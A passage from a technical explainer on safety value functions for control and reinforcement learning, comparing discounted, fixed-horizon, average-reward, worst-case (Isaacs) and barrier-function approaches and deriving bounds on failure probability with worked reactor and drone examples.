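doorway: 0.6 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.4 × 0.94ⁿ.

At n = 1 these give 1 for the aisle and 0.97 for the doorway, as they should. At n = 100 they give 0.44 and 0.22, and by the end of a ten-minute flight about 0.003 and 0.001. The terms with 0.94 soon become negligible, after which both probabilities shrink by one per cent a second and the aisle's remains twice the doorway's. Both approach zero as n grows, so the probability of never failing is zero for both areas and cannot be used to rank them.

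The aisle has no immediate hazard, but it can lead to the doorway, which is enough to make eventual failure certain. More generally, in any finite system where failure is possible from every safe state, there is a number of steps N and a probability q > 0 such that the chance of failing within the next N steps is at least q from every safe state. The chance of surviving k such periods is then at most (1 − q)^k, which tends to zero as k grows. The heated rooms of Abate and colleagues have the same problem. Their noise is Gaussian and therefore unbounded, so the temperatures will eventually leave the range under any policy. Abate and colleagues avoid a useless answer of zero by fixing the horizon in advance.

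### Fixing the horizon

With a horizon of T steps, the chance constraint is p_T(s) ≥ 1 − δ. The most direct way to estimate p_T is to fly complete episodes, label each one 1 if it stayed safe and 0 if it didn't, and fit the critic to the labels, which involve no discount or bootstrapping. A small δ requires many labels, though. Even if no flight fails, it takes about 3,000 flights from the same state to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure probability above one in a thousand. A network that generalizes across states may need fewer flights from each, but then the claim depends on how well it generalizes.

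A bootstrapped critic can learn p_n(s) if it takes the number of remaining steps, n, as an extra input. Its target is I(s) times its estimate for s′ with n − 1 steps left. Since the values at n = 0 are fixed, the recursion has a unique solution without a discount. Each recorded transition can be used to train the critic for every n. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) also indexes the probability by the number of steps, and looks for provable lower bounds on it.

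Errors still accumulate, but slowly. If each update adds a systematic error of at most ε, the estimate at horizon T is off by at most Tε, because averaging over next states doesn't enlarge an error. To keep the total error within a permitted risk of 0.001 over a 600-step flight, the error per step has to stay below about two in a million.

The counter also has to count down during the flight. A filter that at every moment requires a high probability of surviving the *next* ten minutes permits a new risk each time, and these risks add up. Even across a hundred separate ten-minute flights that each just meet a limit of one in a thousand, the probability of at least one failure is nearly 10 per cent.

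### Correcting for the discount

An engineer who already has a discounted critic can extract a bound from it. If the first failure comes at or before step T, then γ^τ is at least γ^T. Hence D(s) is at least γ^T times the probability of failing by step T, which gives

P(failure by step T) ≤ D(s) / γ^T.

The usefulness of the bound depends on both γ and T. If the hazard is one in a million per step, the true probability of failing within 1,000 steps is 0.001. At γ = 0.999, the critic's value is also about 0.001, and the bound is 0.0027. At γ = 0.99, the value is 0.0001 and the bound is 2.3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. As a rough rule, 1 − γ should be no larger than 1/T. But a larger γ slows convergence, and the critic needs about ten times as many updates at 0.999 as at 0.99.

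Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, use a similar correction to train policies. They limit a discounted sum of the probabilities of being unsafe at each step, so that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle the constraint, and then tighten the limit. In effect, their slack term requires

sum over t of γ^t P(s_t unsafe) ≤ δγ^T.

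Dividing by γ^T shows that the undiscounted failure probabilities up to step T sum to at most δ, and the probability of at least one failure cannot exceed that sum. This guarantees that the policy meets the chance constraint up to step T, but not beyond. For δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and T = 100, the slack lowers the limit on the discounted sum from 1 to 0.0037.

Paternain and colleagues' proof that some policy can satisfy the tightened constraint assumes there is a policy whose probability of *ever* failing is at most γ^T(1 − γ)δ, or 0.000037 with these numbers. If every state carries some hazard, no such policy exists, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the constraint has a solution, though it may still have one.

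### Using the decay rate

The warehouse example suggests learning the rate at which safety decays. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) does this with a critic that learns the largest eigenvalue and its eigenfunction, the counterpart of the list (2, 1). The eigenvalue measures the policy's long-run safety, and the eigenfunction compares how safe different states are. Both are well defined without a discount under the usual conditions, including that the system can get from any safe state to any other before failing.

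A state's eigenvector entry and the eigenvalue together give a lower bound on the probability of staying safe over a given horizon, though neither is that probability itself. Scaling the eigenvector so that its largest entry is 1 turns (2, 1) into (1, 0.5). No entry then exceeds the corresponding entry of the starting list (1, 1), and multiplying both by Q preserves this order because Q has no negative entries. So the probability of staying safe for T steps is at least the state's scaled eigenvector entry times the eigenvalue to the power T. At 100 seconds, the bound is 0.37 for the aisle and 0.18 for the doorway, while the true values are 0.44 and 0.22.

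The bound can be too loose to show that a short flight meets a strict chance constraint. In the doorway it never exceeds 0.5, although the true probability of surviving one second is 0.97. Over a long flight, small errors in the eigenvalue matter more because it is raised to the power of the number of steps. For example, 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37, whereas 0.998^1000 ≈ 0.14. Guaranteeing a 0.999 probability of staying safe over 1,000 steps requires an eigenvalue within about a millionth of 1, and a learned estimate precise enough to detect that difference.

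### Average reward and the need for a refuge

Another way to avoid the discount is to give the system a reward of 1 for each step in an acceptable state and measure the long-run average reward. *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (Omidi, Petrik and colleagues, 2025) shows that the highest achievable average equals the highest probability of staying safe forever, provided that failures are permanent. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Because failures are permanent, the system is in an acceptable state at step k only if it has not failed by then. The probability of this never rises as k grows, so it converges to the probability of never failing, and its long-run average converges to the same number.

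The average reward equals the probability of never failing only if failure is permanent. A robot that hits something once in every hundred steps and carries on has an average reward of 0.99, but its probability of never failing is zero. A simulator that lets the robot continue after a collision therefore has to be changed before the method applies.

Both papers compute the average with a linear program and test it on an inverted pendulum with 201 × 201 states and 81 possible torques. They compare the set of states that are safe with probability 1 to the safe sets from the discounted formulation of Akametalu and colleagues. The two roughly matched without a discount. In the 2026 results, the discounted set grew beyond the true one as the discount became stronger, most visibly at a γ of about 0.97. From each of the extra states, every policy has some probability of failing. When the 2025 paper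 lowered the required probability from 1 towards 0.4, the pendulum's safe set nearly doubled, while that of a simpler system, a point that accelerates along a line, hardly changed.

These results hold for a finite model estimated from 100 simulated disturbances per state and action. The 2026 paper warns that its guarantees do not automatically extend to the original continuous system. Over an endless horizon this matters a great deal, because a rare gust can separate a probability of 1 from a probability of 0, and a gust that occurs once in a thousand steps is missing from 100 samples nine times out of ten. (The pendulum's disturbances had a fixed limit, which makes such a surprise less likely there.)

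Average reward removes the distortion due to discounting, but the probability of never failing is still uninformative where it is zero. In the two-area warehouse, the average reward is zero from both areas. It can be positive only if the system has a refuge, where it can stay without ever failing. In the 2026 paper's example, a ship in random wind tries to reach a port without hitting an island or the river banks, and its refuge is a patch of shallow water where it can anchor and nothing moves it. When Omidi and colleagues required a 95 per cent chance of never failing, the ship ended up at anchor with probability 0.87 and reached the port with probability 0.08. When they required 65 per cent, it never stayed at anchor, reached the port with probability 0.67 and failed with probability 0.33.

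When a task comes with a chance constraint, an accurate probability may not be enough to find the best policy. Suppose a robot can either wait safely or keep attempting a task until it succeeds, with probability 0.8, or fails, with probability 0.2. The permitted risk is 0.1. If the robot's choice depends only on its current state, any positive chance of attempting the task at each step means it will eventually succeed or fail, so it fails with probability 0.2. To stay within the permitted risk, it must then wait forever. But if the robot tosses a coin once at the start and sticks to the result, it fails with probability 0.1 and succeeds with probability 0.4. Omidi and colleagues prove that the loss from ignoring such policies can be arbitrarily close to 1. The loss was modest in the ship example. At a required safety of 0.932, a policy with one random switch reached the port with probability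 0.160, compared with 0.138 without the switch.

In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove a theorem about systems with known, continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded safe region, and independent disturbances that can take any value in a known bounded set. In such a system, the probability of staying safe forever is positive from some state if and only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set, meaning a non-empty set that no sequence of allowed disturbances can push the system out of.

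Wu and colleagues turn the theorem into a two-part test. They first compute a robust invariant set from the dynamics and the bounds on the disturbances, which doesn't require knowing how likely each disturbance is. Then they use sampled disturbances to certify, with a stated confidence, that the system has at least a 1 − ε probability of reaching this set within a finite time without failing first. In these systems, a chance constraint over an infinite horizon therefore depends on a worst-case guarantee for at least part of the safe region.

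## What a critic must compute to support a worst-case guarantee

Finding a robust invariant set like the one in Wu and colleagues' test, or checking that a state has a positive worst-case margin, requires a recursion that uses the most harmful next state instead of an average over next states.

Let d be the disturbance, which is everything the controller does not choose, and let D be the set of disturbances that the model allows. The next state is then s′ = f(s, a, d), and the recursion, called the Isaacs equation, is

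V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of min over d in D of V(f(s, a, d)) }.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses this equation with a step counter and a finite horizon, so it needs no discount. In that paper, d stands for gusts, hostile agents, and modeling errors, such as friction the engineer left out.

A worst-case critic can alternate between minimizing over disturbances and minimizing over time at each step, because the lowest margin over all disturbances and times is the same whichever minimum is taken first. The order does matter when an average replaces the minimum over disturbances. For the reactor that recovers, the middle state gets min{10, −4} = −4 and the start gets min{1, −4} = −4, which is the lowest margin that any run reaches. The critic therefore doesn't need the running minimum as an extra input.

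### Who moves first

Suppose the drone is in a narrow aisle, where it can lean left or right and a gust can push it left or right. If both go the same way, the drone hits the shelves and its margin is −1. Otherwise the margin is 2. With the maximum over actions outside the minimum over disturbances, the gust is chosen after the action, so the value is −1. With the order reversed, the drone knows the gust before it acts and leans against it, so the value is 2. Reversing the order can never lower the value.

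The Isaacs equation therefore uses the cautious order, in which the controller chooses first and the disturbance responds. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) says this order gives the disturbance an "informational advantage". *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls the controller the leader, the disturbance the follower, and the result the lower value of the game.

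A guarantee against every gust has to cover the gust that happens to be worst for the drone's action, even though the wind doesn't react to that action. If the controller follows a fixed rule, an opponent who chooses each gust after seeing the action can do no more harm than gusts that could occur by chance. The controller sees the state before each action, so it can correct for past gusts but cannot anticipate the present one. The reverse order, in which the controller acts after the gust is chosen, would suit a drone with a sensor that measures each gust before it arrives.

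The order also matters for network design. In the algorithm of Wang, Hu and colleagues, the network that chooses disturbances receives only the state. That is enough when the state determines the controller's action, but during training the controller samples its actions at random, and the network cannot adjust the disturbance to the sampled action. Oh and colleagues give their disturbance network the action as well as the state. Their safety filter evaluates many candidate actions, including some that the trained controller would never choose, and needs a harmful disturbance for each.

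### Why sampled noise does not produce the minimum

Suppose the reactor is at margin 2, and on the next step its pump trips with probability 0.001, which takes the margin to −4 for good. Otherwise the margin rises to 10 and stays there. A critic trained on sampled transitions converges to

V = (1 − γ) × 2 + γ (0.999 × 2 − 0.001 × 4) = 2 − 0.006γ.

This is at least 1.994 for every γ, while the worst-case margin is −4. Changing the discount doesn't help, because it only changes how much the future counts relative to the present, not how much bad next states count relative to good ones. More data doesn't help either, because it only makes the estimate of the average more precise.

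To learn −4, the critic must be trained on an explicit minimum over disturbances. In a simulator, a program can try several disturbances from the same state and keep the lowest result. For larger systems, researchers usually train a critic Q(s, a, d) that also takes the disturbance as an input. They train it alongside an adversary, a second policy that chooses d to make Q small. Both methods need control over the disturbance, or at least a record of it, so neither works with a log of real flights in which nobody measured the gusts.

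In their survey, Ganai and colleagues likewise consider learned reachability values rigorous only for deterministic dynamics or for uncertain dynamics with known bounds.

Taking the minimum does not remove the error due to discounting. Oh and colleagues prove their safety theorem for the undiscounted Isaacs equation but train their critic on a discounted version. Discounting can make the critic miss a distant failure, as in the dying battery example.

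### Bounded and unbounded noise

The worst-case recursion does not use probabilities. It treats a gust that comes every minute the same as one that comes once in a century, and it ignores any gust outside the disturbance set D.

Gaussian noise makes the worst-case reading useless for most systems. Its density is positive everywhere, so the disturbance set D must include gusts of any size, even those ten standard deviations from the mean, which have a probability of about 10⁻²³. If the noise acts directly on the state, a single step can take the system from any state into the failure set, so every state is unsafe. The exceptions are systems in which the noise cannot affect the variables that determine failure.

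Engineers who want a worst-case guarantee therefore choose a bounded D. For a simulated four-legged robot, Oh and colleagues allow a push of up to 50 newtons, in any direction and at any point on the torso. They treat such bounds as part of the operating conditions the guarantee is meant to cover. The guarantee excludes stronger pushes, and allowing them could shrink the set of safe states but not enlarge it.

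### "Almost surely" and "against every disturbance"

A system is safe almost surely if its probability of failure is zero. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) require the number of damaging steps to stay within a budget with probability 1. For each state and action, they compute the smallest budget that suffices, using a recursion that takes the worst next state among those with positive probability. Raising a transition's probability from one in a billion to one half does not change this budget, but lowering it to zero can. A critic that supports an almost-sure guarantee must therefore also compute an extreme value instead of an average.

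The almost-sure and worst-case guarantees can differ even when the engineer's set D matches the range of the random noise. If gusts are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and the drone touches the shelves only when a gust is exactly 1, it is safe almost surely but its worst-case margin is zero. Such boundary cases rarely matter in practice.

Disturbances that stay the same from step to step matter more. Suppose a drone carries a parcel of unknown mass, either one kilogram or two. A random model draws the mass once, at take-off, and a controller can work it out in the first few seconds. If the engineer treats the mass as a disturbance in the Isaacs equation, the mass can change every second. The drone may then be unsafe in the worst case because of mass sequences that have probability zero under the random model, even though it is safe almost surely.

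### From a truncated noise set to a probability

An engineer with Gaussian noise can cut off its tails, compute a worst-case guarantee for the remaining set E, and convert the result into a probability. Gleason, Vinod and Oishi (2017), in *Underapproximation of Reach-Avoid Sets for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems via Lagrangian Methods*, give the proof. Suppose some policy keeps the system safe for T steps against every sequence of disturbances in E, and that each step's disturbance is independent and falls in E with probability q. All T disturbances fall in E with probability q^T, and then the system is certainly safe. Runs in which some disturbance falls outside E can only add to the probability of safety. Hence

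P(safe for T steps) ≥ q^T.

To guarantee a probability β over T steps, the set E must have a per-step coverage of q = β^(1/T), which is very close to 1 when T is large. The following figures are for 1,000 steps and one-dimensional Gaussian noise.

| Coverage at each step | Chance that all 1,000 disturbances fall in E | Half-width of E in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 37% | 3.3 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 3.9 |
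| 99.995% | 95% | 4.1 |
| 99.9999% | 99.9% | 4.9 |

The 37 per cent is a lower bound. The true probability of safety may be much higher, since a gust just outside E need not cause a crash, but the worst-case calculation does not show that it is. For the calculation to guarantee a risk of at most one in a thousand over the drone's ten-minute flight of 600 steps, E can leave out no more than about 1.7 gusts in a million.

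A 95 per cent guarantee over 1,000 steps requires almost the same coverage whether or not the gusts are independent. If each step has at most a 0.00005 chance of leaving E, the chance that any of the 1,000 steps does so is at most 0.05, even if gusts come in clusters. At 99.9 per cent coverage, adding up the risks gives a bound of 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which provides no guarantee.

The worst-case calculation is conservative. With Gaussian noise, E needs to grow only slowly to cover a longer horizon, but the calculation must allow for a disturbance at the edge of E, in the most harmful direction, at every step. Gleason and colleagues compared their safe sets with the exact ones for a point that accelerates along a line, at a required probability of 0.8, and found that the gap widened as the horizon grew from one step to five. Their calculation took about one second, while the exact method took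 eight seconds on a coarse grid and sixty on a finer one.

A year later, Gleason, Vinod and Oishi (2018), in *Lagrangian Approximations for Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube*, added the opposite bound. They let the controller also choose the disturbance, from a set O. If the system still fails, then every sequence of disturbances from O leads to failure. For 1,000 steps and a required probability of 0.95, O covers 99.7 per cent of disturbances at each step, so the probability that all 1,000 fall in O is 0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05. A state that fails this test therefore has at least a 5 per cent probability of failure under any policy. States that pass but are not safe against all of E remain undecided. Many different sets have the right coverage, so Gleason and colleagues also combine the results for several of them to leave fewer states undecided.

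### An adversary with random noise left over

Some models have both an adversary and random noise. For example, the safety equation of Rao and colleagues minimizes over disturbances but averages over the next states still possible once the disturbance is fixed. The equation keeps its worst-case meaning if the action and the disturbance fully determine the next state, because there is then only one state to average over, but its meaning is otherwise unclear.

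Suppose the reactor starts at margin 2 and cools to margin 10, and the adversary then has two options. Warm cooling water always lowers the margin to 1. A dip in the power supply makes the pump hold (margin 10) or trip (margin −4) with equal chance, so the average margin is 3. An adversary that minimizes the average chooses the warm water, which never causes failure. The middle state and the start therefore both get the value 1, even though the power dip would cause failure half the time.

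The value of 1 is neither the worst-case margin, which is −4, nor a safety probability, which the power dip would reduce to one half. It also overstates the lowest expected smallest margin the adversary could cause, since the power dip gives E[M] = (2 − 4)/2 = −1.

Either of two changes would give the value a clear meaning. The engineer can bound the leftover noise and let the adversary choose it too, which yields −4. Or the engineer can fix the horizon and replace the margin with 1 for acceptable states and 0 for failures. The recursion then gives the highest safety probability that the controller can guarantee against any choice of disturbances. In this example, the adversary would choose the power dip, and the value would be 1/2, which is correct.

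Training can also introduce randomness. Oh and colleagues and Wang, Hu and colleagues train their critics on disturbances that the adversary draws at random from its policy, so the critics' targets average over those draws. Suppose a state has margin 10, and one disturbance leads to a margin of −1 while another leaves it at 10. If the adversary picks the harmful disturbance 90 per cent of the time, the average is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 10 = 0.1. Because this is positive, the critic rates the state as safe, even though the adversary has found a disturbance that always causes failure.

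### What a trained adversary can show

When a trained adversary makes a controller fail in the simulator, anyone can replay the recorded sequence of disturbances and actions there and reproduce the failure. This disproves the claim that the controller is safe from that starting state against everything in D. Another controller might still be safe there, and the real robot may behave differently from the simulated one.

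When the adversary finds no failure, the controller may be safe or the adversary may be weak. The worst-case value is the minimum of Q(s, a, d) over all d in D, but a trained adversary supplies only one candidate, d̂. Since Q(s, a, d̂) can't be lower than that minimum, a weak adversary makes the score too high.

In pendulum experiments by Wang, Hu and colleagues, a controller's win rate depended on which adversary it faced. The controller had to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there while the adversary applied opposing torques. One baseline controller won 80 per cent of its games against the adversary it had trained with, but only 61 per cent against the adversary from the team's own algorithm. In a second version of the experiment, the team's controller won 79 per cent of games against its own adversary and 67 per cent against one from a simplified version of the same algorithm. A controller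 learns to resist the attacks it meets in training, and the adversary it trains with may never discover the others. To reduce this problem, the earlier method ISAACS keeps a leaderboard of past adversaries, according to *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026).

The available theorems do not rule out undiscovered attacks. Wang, Hu and colleagues prove that training converges to a local equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. Oh and colleagues show that if their adversary is the best among those with similar network parameters, an action that passes their filter's test against it also passes against the rest of that group. An adversary with a quite different strategy, such as pushing the robot from the other side, may fall outside that group.

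Their two experiments provide evidence of different strength. On the four-legged robot, the new filter kept the robot safe in all 50 trials against a trained adversary, while a filter that switches to a fallback controller at the last moment did so in only 38 per cent. These failures show that the second filter gives no worst-case guarantee in that simulator, but the new filter's 50 successes do not prove that it gives one. Even against that adversary, 50 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6 per cent.

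The other system was a pendulum with two state variables. Oh and colleagues fixed the filtered controller's action at every point of a grid and numerically computed the most harmful disturbance. All 20 trajectories that started near the edge of the learned safe set stayed safe. This is much better evidence because, up to the accuracy of the grid, the disturbance was the worst possible for that controller. Such a grid is not feasible for a robot with 36 state variables, so Oh and colleagues recommend verifying such systems separately after training. One method is statistical calibration, which yields a probability rather than a worst-case guarantee. Another is to simulate the controller against an adversary ahead of time while the robot runs, but this can miss failures that a stronger adversary would cause.

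## Small examples where the readings disagree, and the bounds that connect them

An engineer who could compute all three quantities exactly, with no training error or weak adversary, would still have to choose among them. Suppose a reactor is ten degrees below its temperature limit, so its margin is 10. The operator picks one of three cooling plans, and after one step the temperature stays constant.

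| Plan | Margin after one step | Expected smallest margin | Safety probability | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 with probability 0.9, otherwise −10 | 8 | 0.9 | −10 |
| B | +1 with probability 0.99, otherwise −20 | 0.79 | 0.99 | −20 |
| C | +0.5 or −1 with equal chance | −0.25 | 0.5 | −1 |

Plan A has the highest expected smallest margin, plan B has the highest safety probability, and plan C has the highest worst-case margin.

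No plan ever leads to a margin above the present one, so the nested expectation equals E[M] here and the ordering from Jensen's inequality plays no part. Discounting doesn't affect the ranking either. A discounted critic gives each plan the value 10(1 − γ) + γE[M], which at γ = 0.99 comes to 8.02, 0.88 and −0.15. (At γ = 0.97 the value of plan C is +0.06, although the plan fails half the time.)

Plan A does best on average because its good outcome is ten degrees below the limit, while B's is only one degree below. If damage begins at the limit, those nine extra degrees may be worth nothing, and A is ten times as likely as B to cause damage. But Plan B has the worst failure of the three. An operator who can repair a reactor that ran ten degrees too hot, but not one that ran twenty degrees too hot, has a reason to prefer A, which the safety probability doesn't reflect.

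The worst-case ranking is the oddest. Strictly, all three plans fail the worst-case test, since each can end above the limit. Ranking them anyway selects the plan with the mildest failure, and that plan fails half the time. A controller that maximizes the worst-case margin does the same whenever no action is safe against every disturbance. (Averaging only the worst tenth of outcomes gives −10, −1.1 and −1, which puts C narrowly ahead of B.)

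### The sign depends on the scale of the margin

A monitor that checks only the sign of the expected smallest margin can accept a plan that usually fails and reject one that rarely does. Suppose a fourth plan has a smallest margin of +10 with probability 0.2 and −1 otherwise. Its expected smallest margin is 2 − 0.8 = +1.2, but it fails 80 per cent of the time. A fifth plan has a smallest margin of +1 with probability 0.99 and −200 otherwise. Its expectation is 0.99 − 2 = −1.01, but it fails only 1 per cent of the time.

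The engineer can reverse the verdict on the fifth plan by clipping the margin function at −1, so that every deeper failure also counts as −1. The expected value then becomes 0.99 − 0.01 = +0.98. The reactor and the set of failure states are unchanged, so the same runs fail.

Capping the good outcomes has a similar effect. With a cap of one degree, plan A leads to +1 with probability 0.9 and to −10 otherwise, so its expected value falls from 8 to −0.1, while plan B's stays at 0.79. Plan B has the higher expected value whenever the cap is below about two degrees.

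If a plan sometimes succeeds and sometimes ends with a negative margin, multiplying all its negative margins by a positive constant k makes E[M] positive for small k and negative for large k. For plan A, the sign changes at k = 9. The sign of E[M] therefore depends on the scale the engineer chose for negative margins, perhaps without noticing, when writing down g.

The other two readings don't have this problem. Any rescaling that keeps positive margins positive, and the rest zero or negative, doesn't change whether M is positive on any run, so the safety probability and the result of the worst-case test stay the same. If the rescaling also preserves the order of margins, the worst-case ranking of the plans doesn't change either.

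Such choices arise in ordinary work. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a four-legged robot on a path one metre wide. They used the margin 0.5² − y², where y is the robot's sideways distance from the centre line. The margin 0.5 − |y| describes the same path, but its average can have the opposite sign. Suppose the robot starts on the centre line and either stays there, with probability 0.6, or ends half a metre off the path. The squared margin averages 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.75 = −0.15, and the plain distance averages 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1.

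In a deterministic system without a discount, both engineers would get the same sign in every state and therefore the same boundary where the value is zero, which makes that boundary sensible to test. The experiments in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, for example, compare the zero level sets of learned values with those of Hamilton–Jacobi solutions. When outcomes are random, the zero level set of an expected margin depends on the scale, so agreement on it is little evidence of how often the system fails.

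### What a positive value guarantees

The value does carry some information about failure if one also knows the range of the margin. Let G be an upper limit on g, such as the cap of 5 for the drone, and let V solve the discounted equation exactly for a fixed policy:

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ E[ min{ g(s), V(s′) } ].

Replacing g(s) by G in the first term, and the minimum by V(s′), can only raise the right-hand side. So V(s) ≤ (1 − γ)G + γ E[V(s′)], and subtracting both sides from G gives

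G − V(s) ≥ γ E[ G − V(s′) ].

The quantity γ^t (G − V(s_t)) therefore never rises on average from one step to the next. Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale. This one is also never negative, and for a non-negative supermartingale the average value at the time τ of the first failure can't exceed the value at the start (runs that never fail count as zero). In a failure state V ≤ g ≤ 0, so G − V is at least G there. Hence G · E[γ^τ] ≤ G − V(s), or

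E[γ^τ] ≤ 1 − V(s)/G.

The left-hand side is the discounted failure probability D(s). As before, dividing it by γ^T bounds the chance of failing by step T, so

P(failure by step T) ≤ γ^(−T) (1 − V(s)/G).

Suppose V is 90 per cent of G and γ is 0.99. The chance of failure within 100 steps is then at most 0.1/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 27 per cent. From 230 steps onward, the bound exceeds 1 and is no longer informative. At 300 steps, for example, it is 2.04.

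No tighter bound is possible from V, G and γ alone. One reactor holds a margin of 10 for 100 steps, then either moves exactly to its limit and stays there, with probability 0.273, or stays at 10 for ever. Its value at γ = 0.99 is 9.0, and its failure probability of 27 per cent is the most the bound allows. Another reactor, which is certain to reach its limit at step 230, has nearly the same value, 9.01.

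If the dynamics are deterministic, the same inequality means that a failure at step τ requires γ^τ ≤ 0.1, so a value of 0.9G guarantees no failure in the first 229 steps. A system with random dynamics may have the same value and a 27 per cent chance of failing by step 100.

The bound holds even for the recovering reactor, which looks safe because the critic gives it a positive value. That value is 1, although the reactor fails half the time. With G = 10 and γ = 0.99, the upper bound on its failure probability is 0.9/0.99², or about 92 per cent, which is weak but correct.

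The ratio V/G is also a lower bound on 1 − E[γ^τ], the chance of reaching the random stop without a failure. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) uses this chance as its discounted safety value.

If the equation has a maximum over actions, the bound applies only to the policy that always takes the maximizing action, not to an ordinary task controller that the critic monitors. The derivation also assumes an exact solution. If a learned value V may be too high by as much as e, the bound becomes γ^(−T)(1 − (V − e)/G), which adds γ^(−T)e/G to the original bound. An error of 1 per cent of G raises the earlier bound of 27 per cent to 30 per cent.

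### Why the bound is usually loose

V never exceeds the present margin g(s), so the bound is always at least 1 − g(s)/G. For example, suppose a drone hovers forever in still air at margin 3, with a cap G of 5. It has no chance of failing, but the bound is 40 per cent even for the present instant.

Certifying a small risk is even harder. To certify a risk of one in a thousand over 600 steps with γ = 0.999, V must be at least 0.99945 times G. With the drone's cap of five metres, the value must be within three millimetres of the cap, so the present margin must be at least that close too.

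Capping the margin at a lower value tightens the bound. If the drone's margin is capped at one metre, hovering at three metres gets the maximum margin and the bound drops to zero. For plan B, ignoring the discount, the original scale gives a bound of 1 − 0.79/10, or 92 per cent, while the true failure probability is 1 per cent. A cap of one degree lowers the bound to 21 per cent. Raising the margin of every failure to zero as well lowers it to 1 − 0.99, or 1 per cent, which matches the true probability.

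By then the margin takes only the values 0 and 1, and the critic is the probability critic with indicator I(s). Bounds for a graded margin are looser because it also measures things such as how much room is left and how deep a failure goes. An engineer therefore has to choose between a rich training signal and a tight bound. A value trained on one scale can't be converted to another, so changing the scale means retraining the critic.

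Discounted costs lead to a similar calculation. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assign a cost of 1 to each unsafe step and allow a cost of δ/(T + 1) per step. Without a discount, a policy whose expected total cost stays within the total allowed fails within the horizon with probability at most δ. With a discount, they divide by γ^T as above, which raises this bound to δ times the average of γ^(−t) over the horizon. At γ = 0.99 and T = 100 that average is about 1.7, so for δ = 5 per cent the bound is 8.6 per cent.

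The factor is 1.7 here rather than 2.7 because the discount shrinks the allowance as well as the charges. Mestres and colleagues discounted anyway because they found it worked better in practice, and they show how to tighten the allowance to restore the original limit. They also stress that the condition is sufficient for the chance constraint but not equivalent to it.

### What a negative value guarantees

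For negative values, the relevant quantity is the depth of the worst failure. Let g never fall below −L, and let N(s) = max(−V(s), 0), which is the size of V(s) when it is negative and 0 otherwise.

In an acceptable state g(s) is positive, so a negative value can come only from negative values at the next step. Dropping the positive terms from the equation gives

N(s) ≤ γ E[ N(s′) ].

Until the first failure, γ^t N(s_t) therefore never falls on average. It also never exceeds γ^t L, and on runs that go on without failing it shrinks to zero. What remains must come from runs that fail, which gives N(s) ≤ L · E[γ^τ]. Since E[γ^τ] is at most the probability of ever failing,

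P(failure) ≥ |V(s)| / L.

Plan C has an expected margin of −0.25 and a worst outcome of −1, so it must fail at least 25 per cent of the time. It actually fails 50 per cent of the time. The fifth plan occasionally ends at −200, so the lower bound on its failure rate is 1.01/200, or about 0.5 per cent. Its actual failure rate is 1 per cent.

Taking a maximum over actions makes this result stronger. No action does better than the maximizing one, so the inequality for N holds whatever the controller does. If the value is negative, every policy therefore fails with probability at least |V|/L. A positive value gives a guarantee only about the best policy.

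An alarm set at zero can thus go off at very different levels of risk. In a deterministic system, a negative value means failure is certain under every policy. In a random system with L = 200, a value of −1 guarantees only that the risk of failure is at least 0.5%. Whether that justifies interrupting a task depends on δ and can't be decided from the sign alone.

Neither bound works in the other direction. A positive value doesn't set a lower limit on the risk of failure, since the hovering drone has no risk, and a negative value doesn't set an upper limit, since failure may be certain.

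### Barrier functions and the same bounds

Control engineers derived these inequalities differently, using stochastic barrier functions. A stochastic barrier function of the state is positive in the safe region, and its expected value can fall only slowly, which lets them bound the probability of leaving the region. Cosner and colleagues trace the method to Kushner and re-prove the bound with Ville's inequality, which says that the probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever rises above a level λ is at most its starting value divided by λ.

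A later version of the theorem covers the discounted critic. *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (Xue, 2024) considers a function v that is at least 1 outside the safe set and nonnegative inside it. If the expected next value of v is at most v/α, for some α between 0 and 1, then the system leaves the safe set within T steps with probability at most v · α^(−T). Setting v = 1 − V/G and α = γ gives the upper bound above.

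Xue notes that the older result required α to be at least 1. That would exclude a discounted critic, because its shortfall G − V may grow on average by a factor of 1/γ at each step. Xue's full theorem also allows adding a constant at each step, which is unnecessary for the critic.

A second theorem in Xue's paper covers negative values. With v = N/L and a growth factor of 1/γ, it gives a version of the lower bound for a fixed horizon:

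P(failure by step T) ≥ (|V|/L − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ^(T+1)).

If V is −1, L is 4 and γ is 0.99, the chance of failure within 300 steps is at least 21 per cent. For 100 steps the lower bound is negative, so it doesn't constrain the probability. As the number of steps T grows, the bound approaches |V|/L, which is 25 per cent here.

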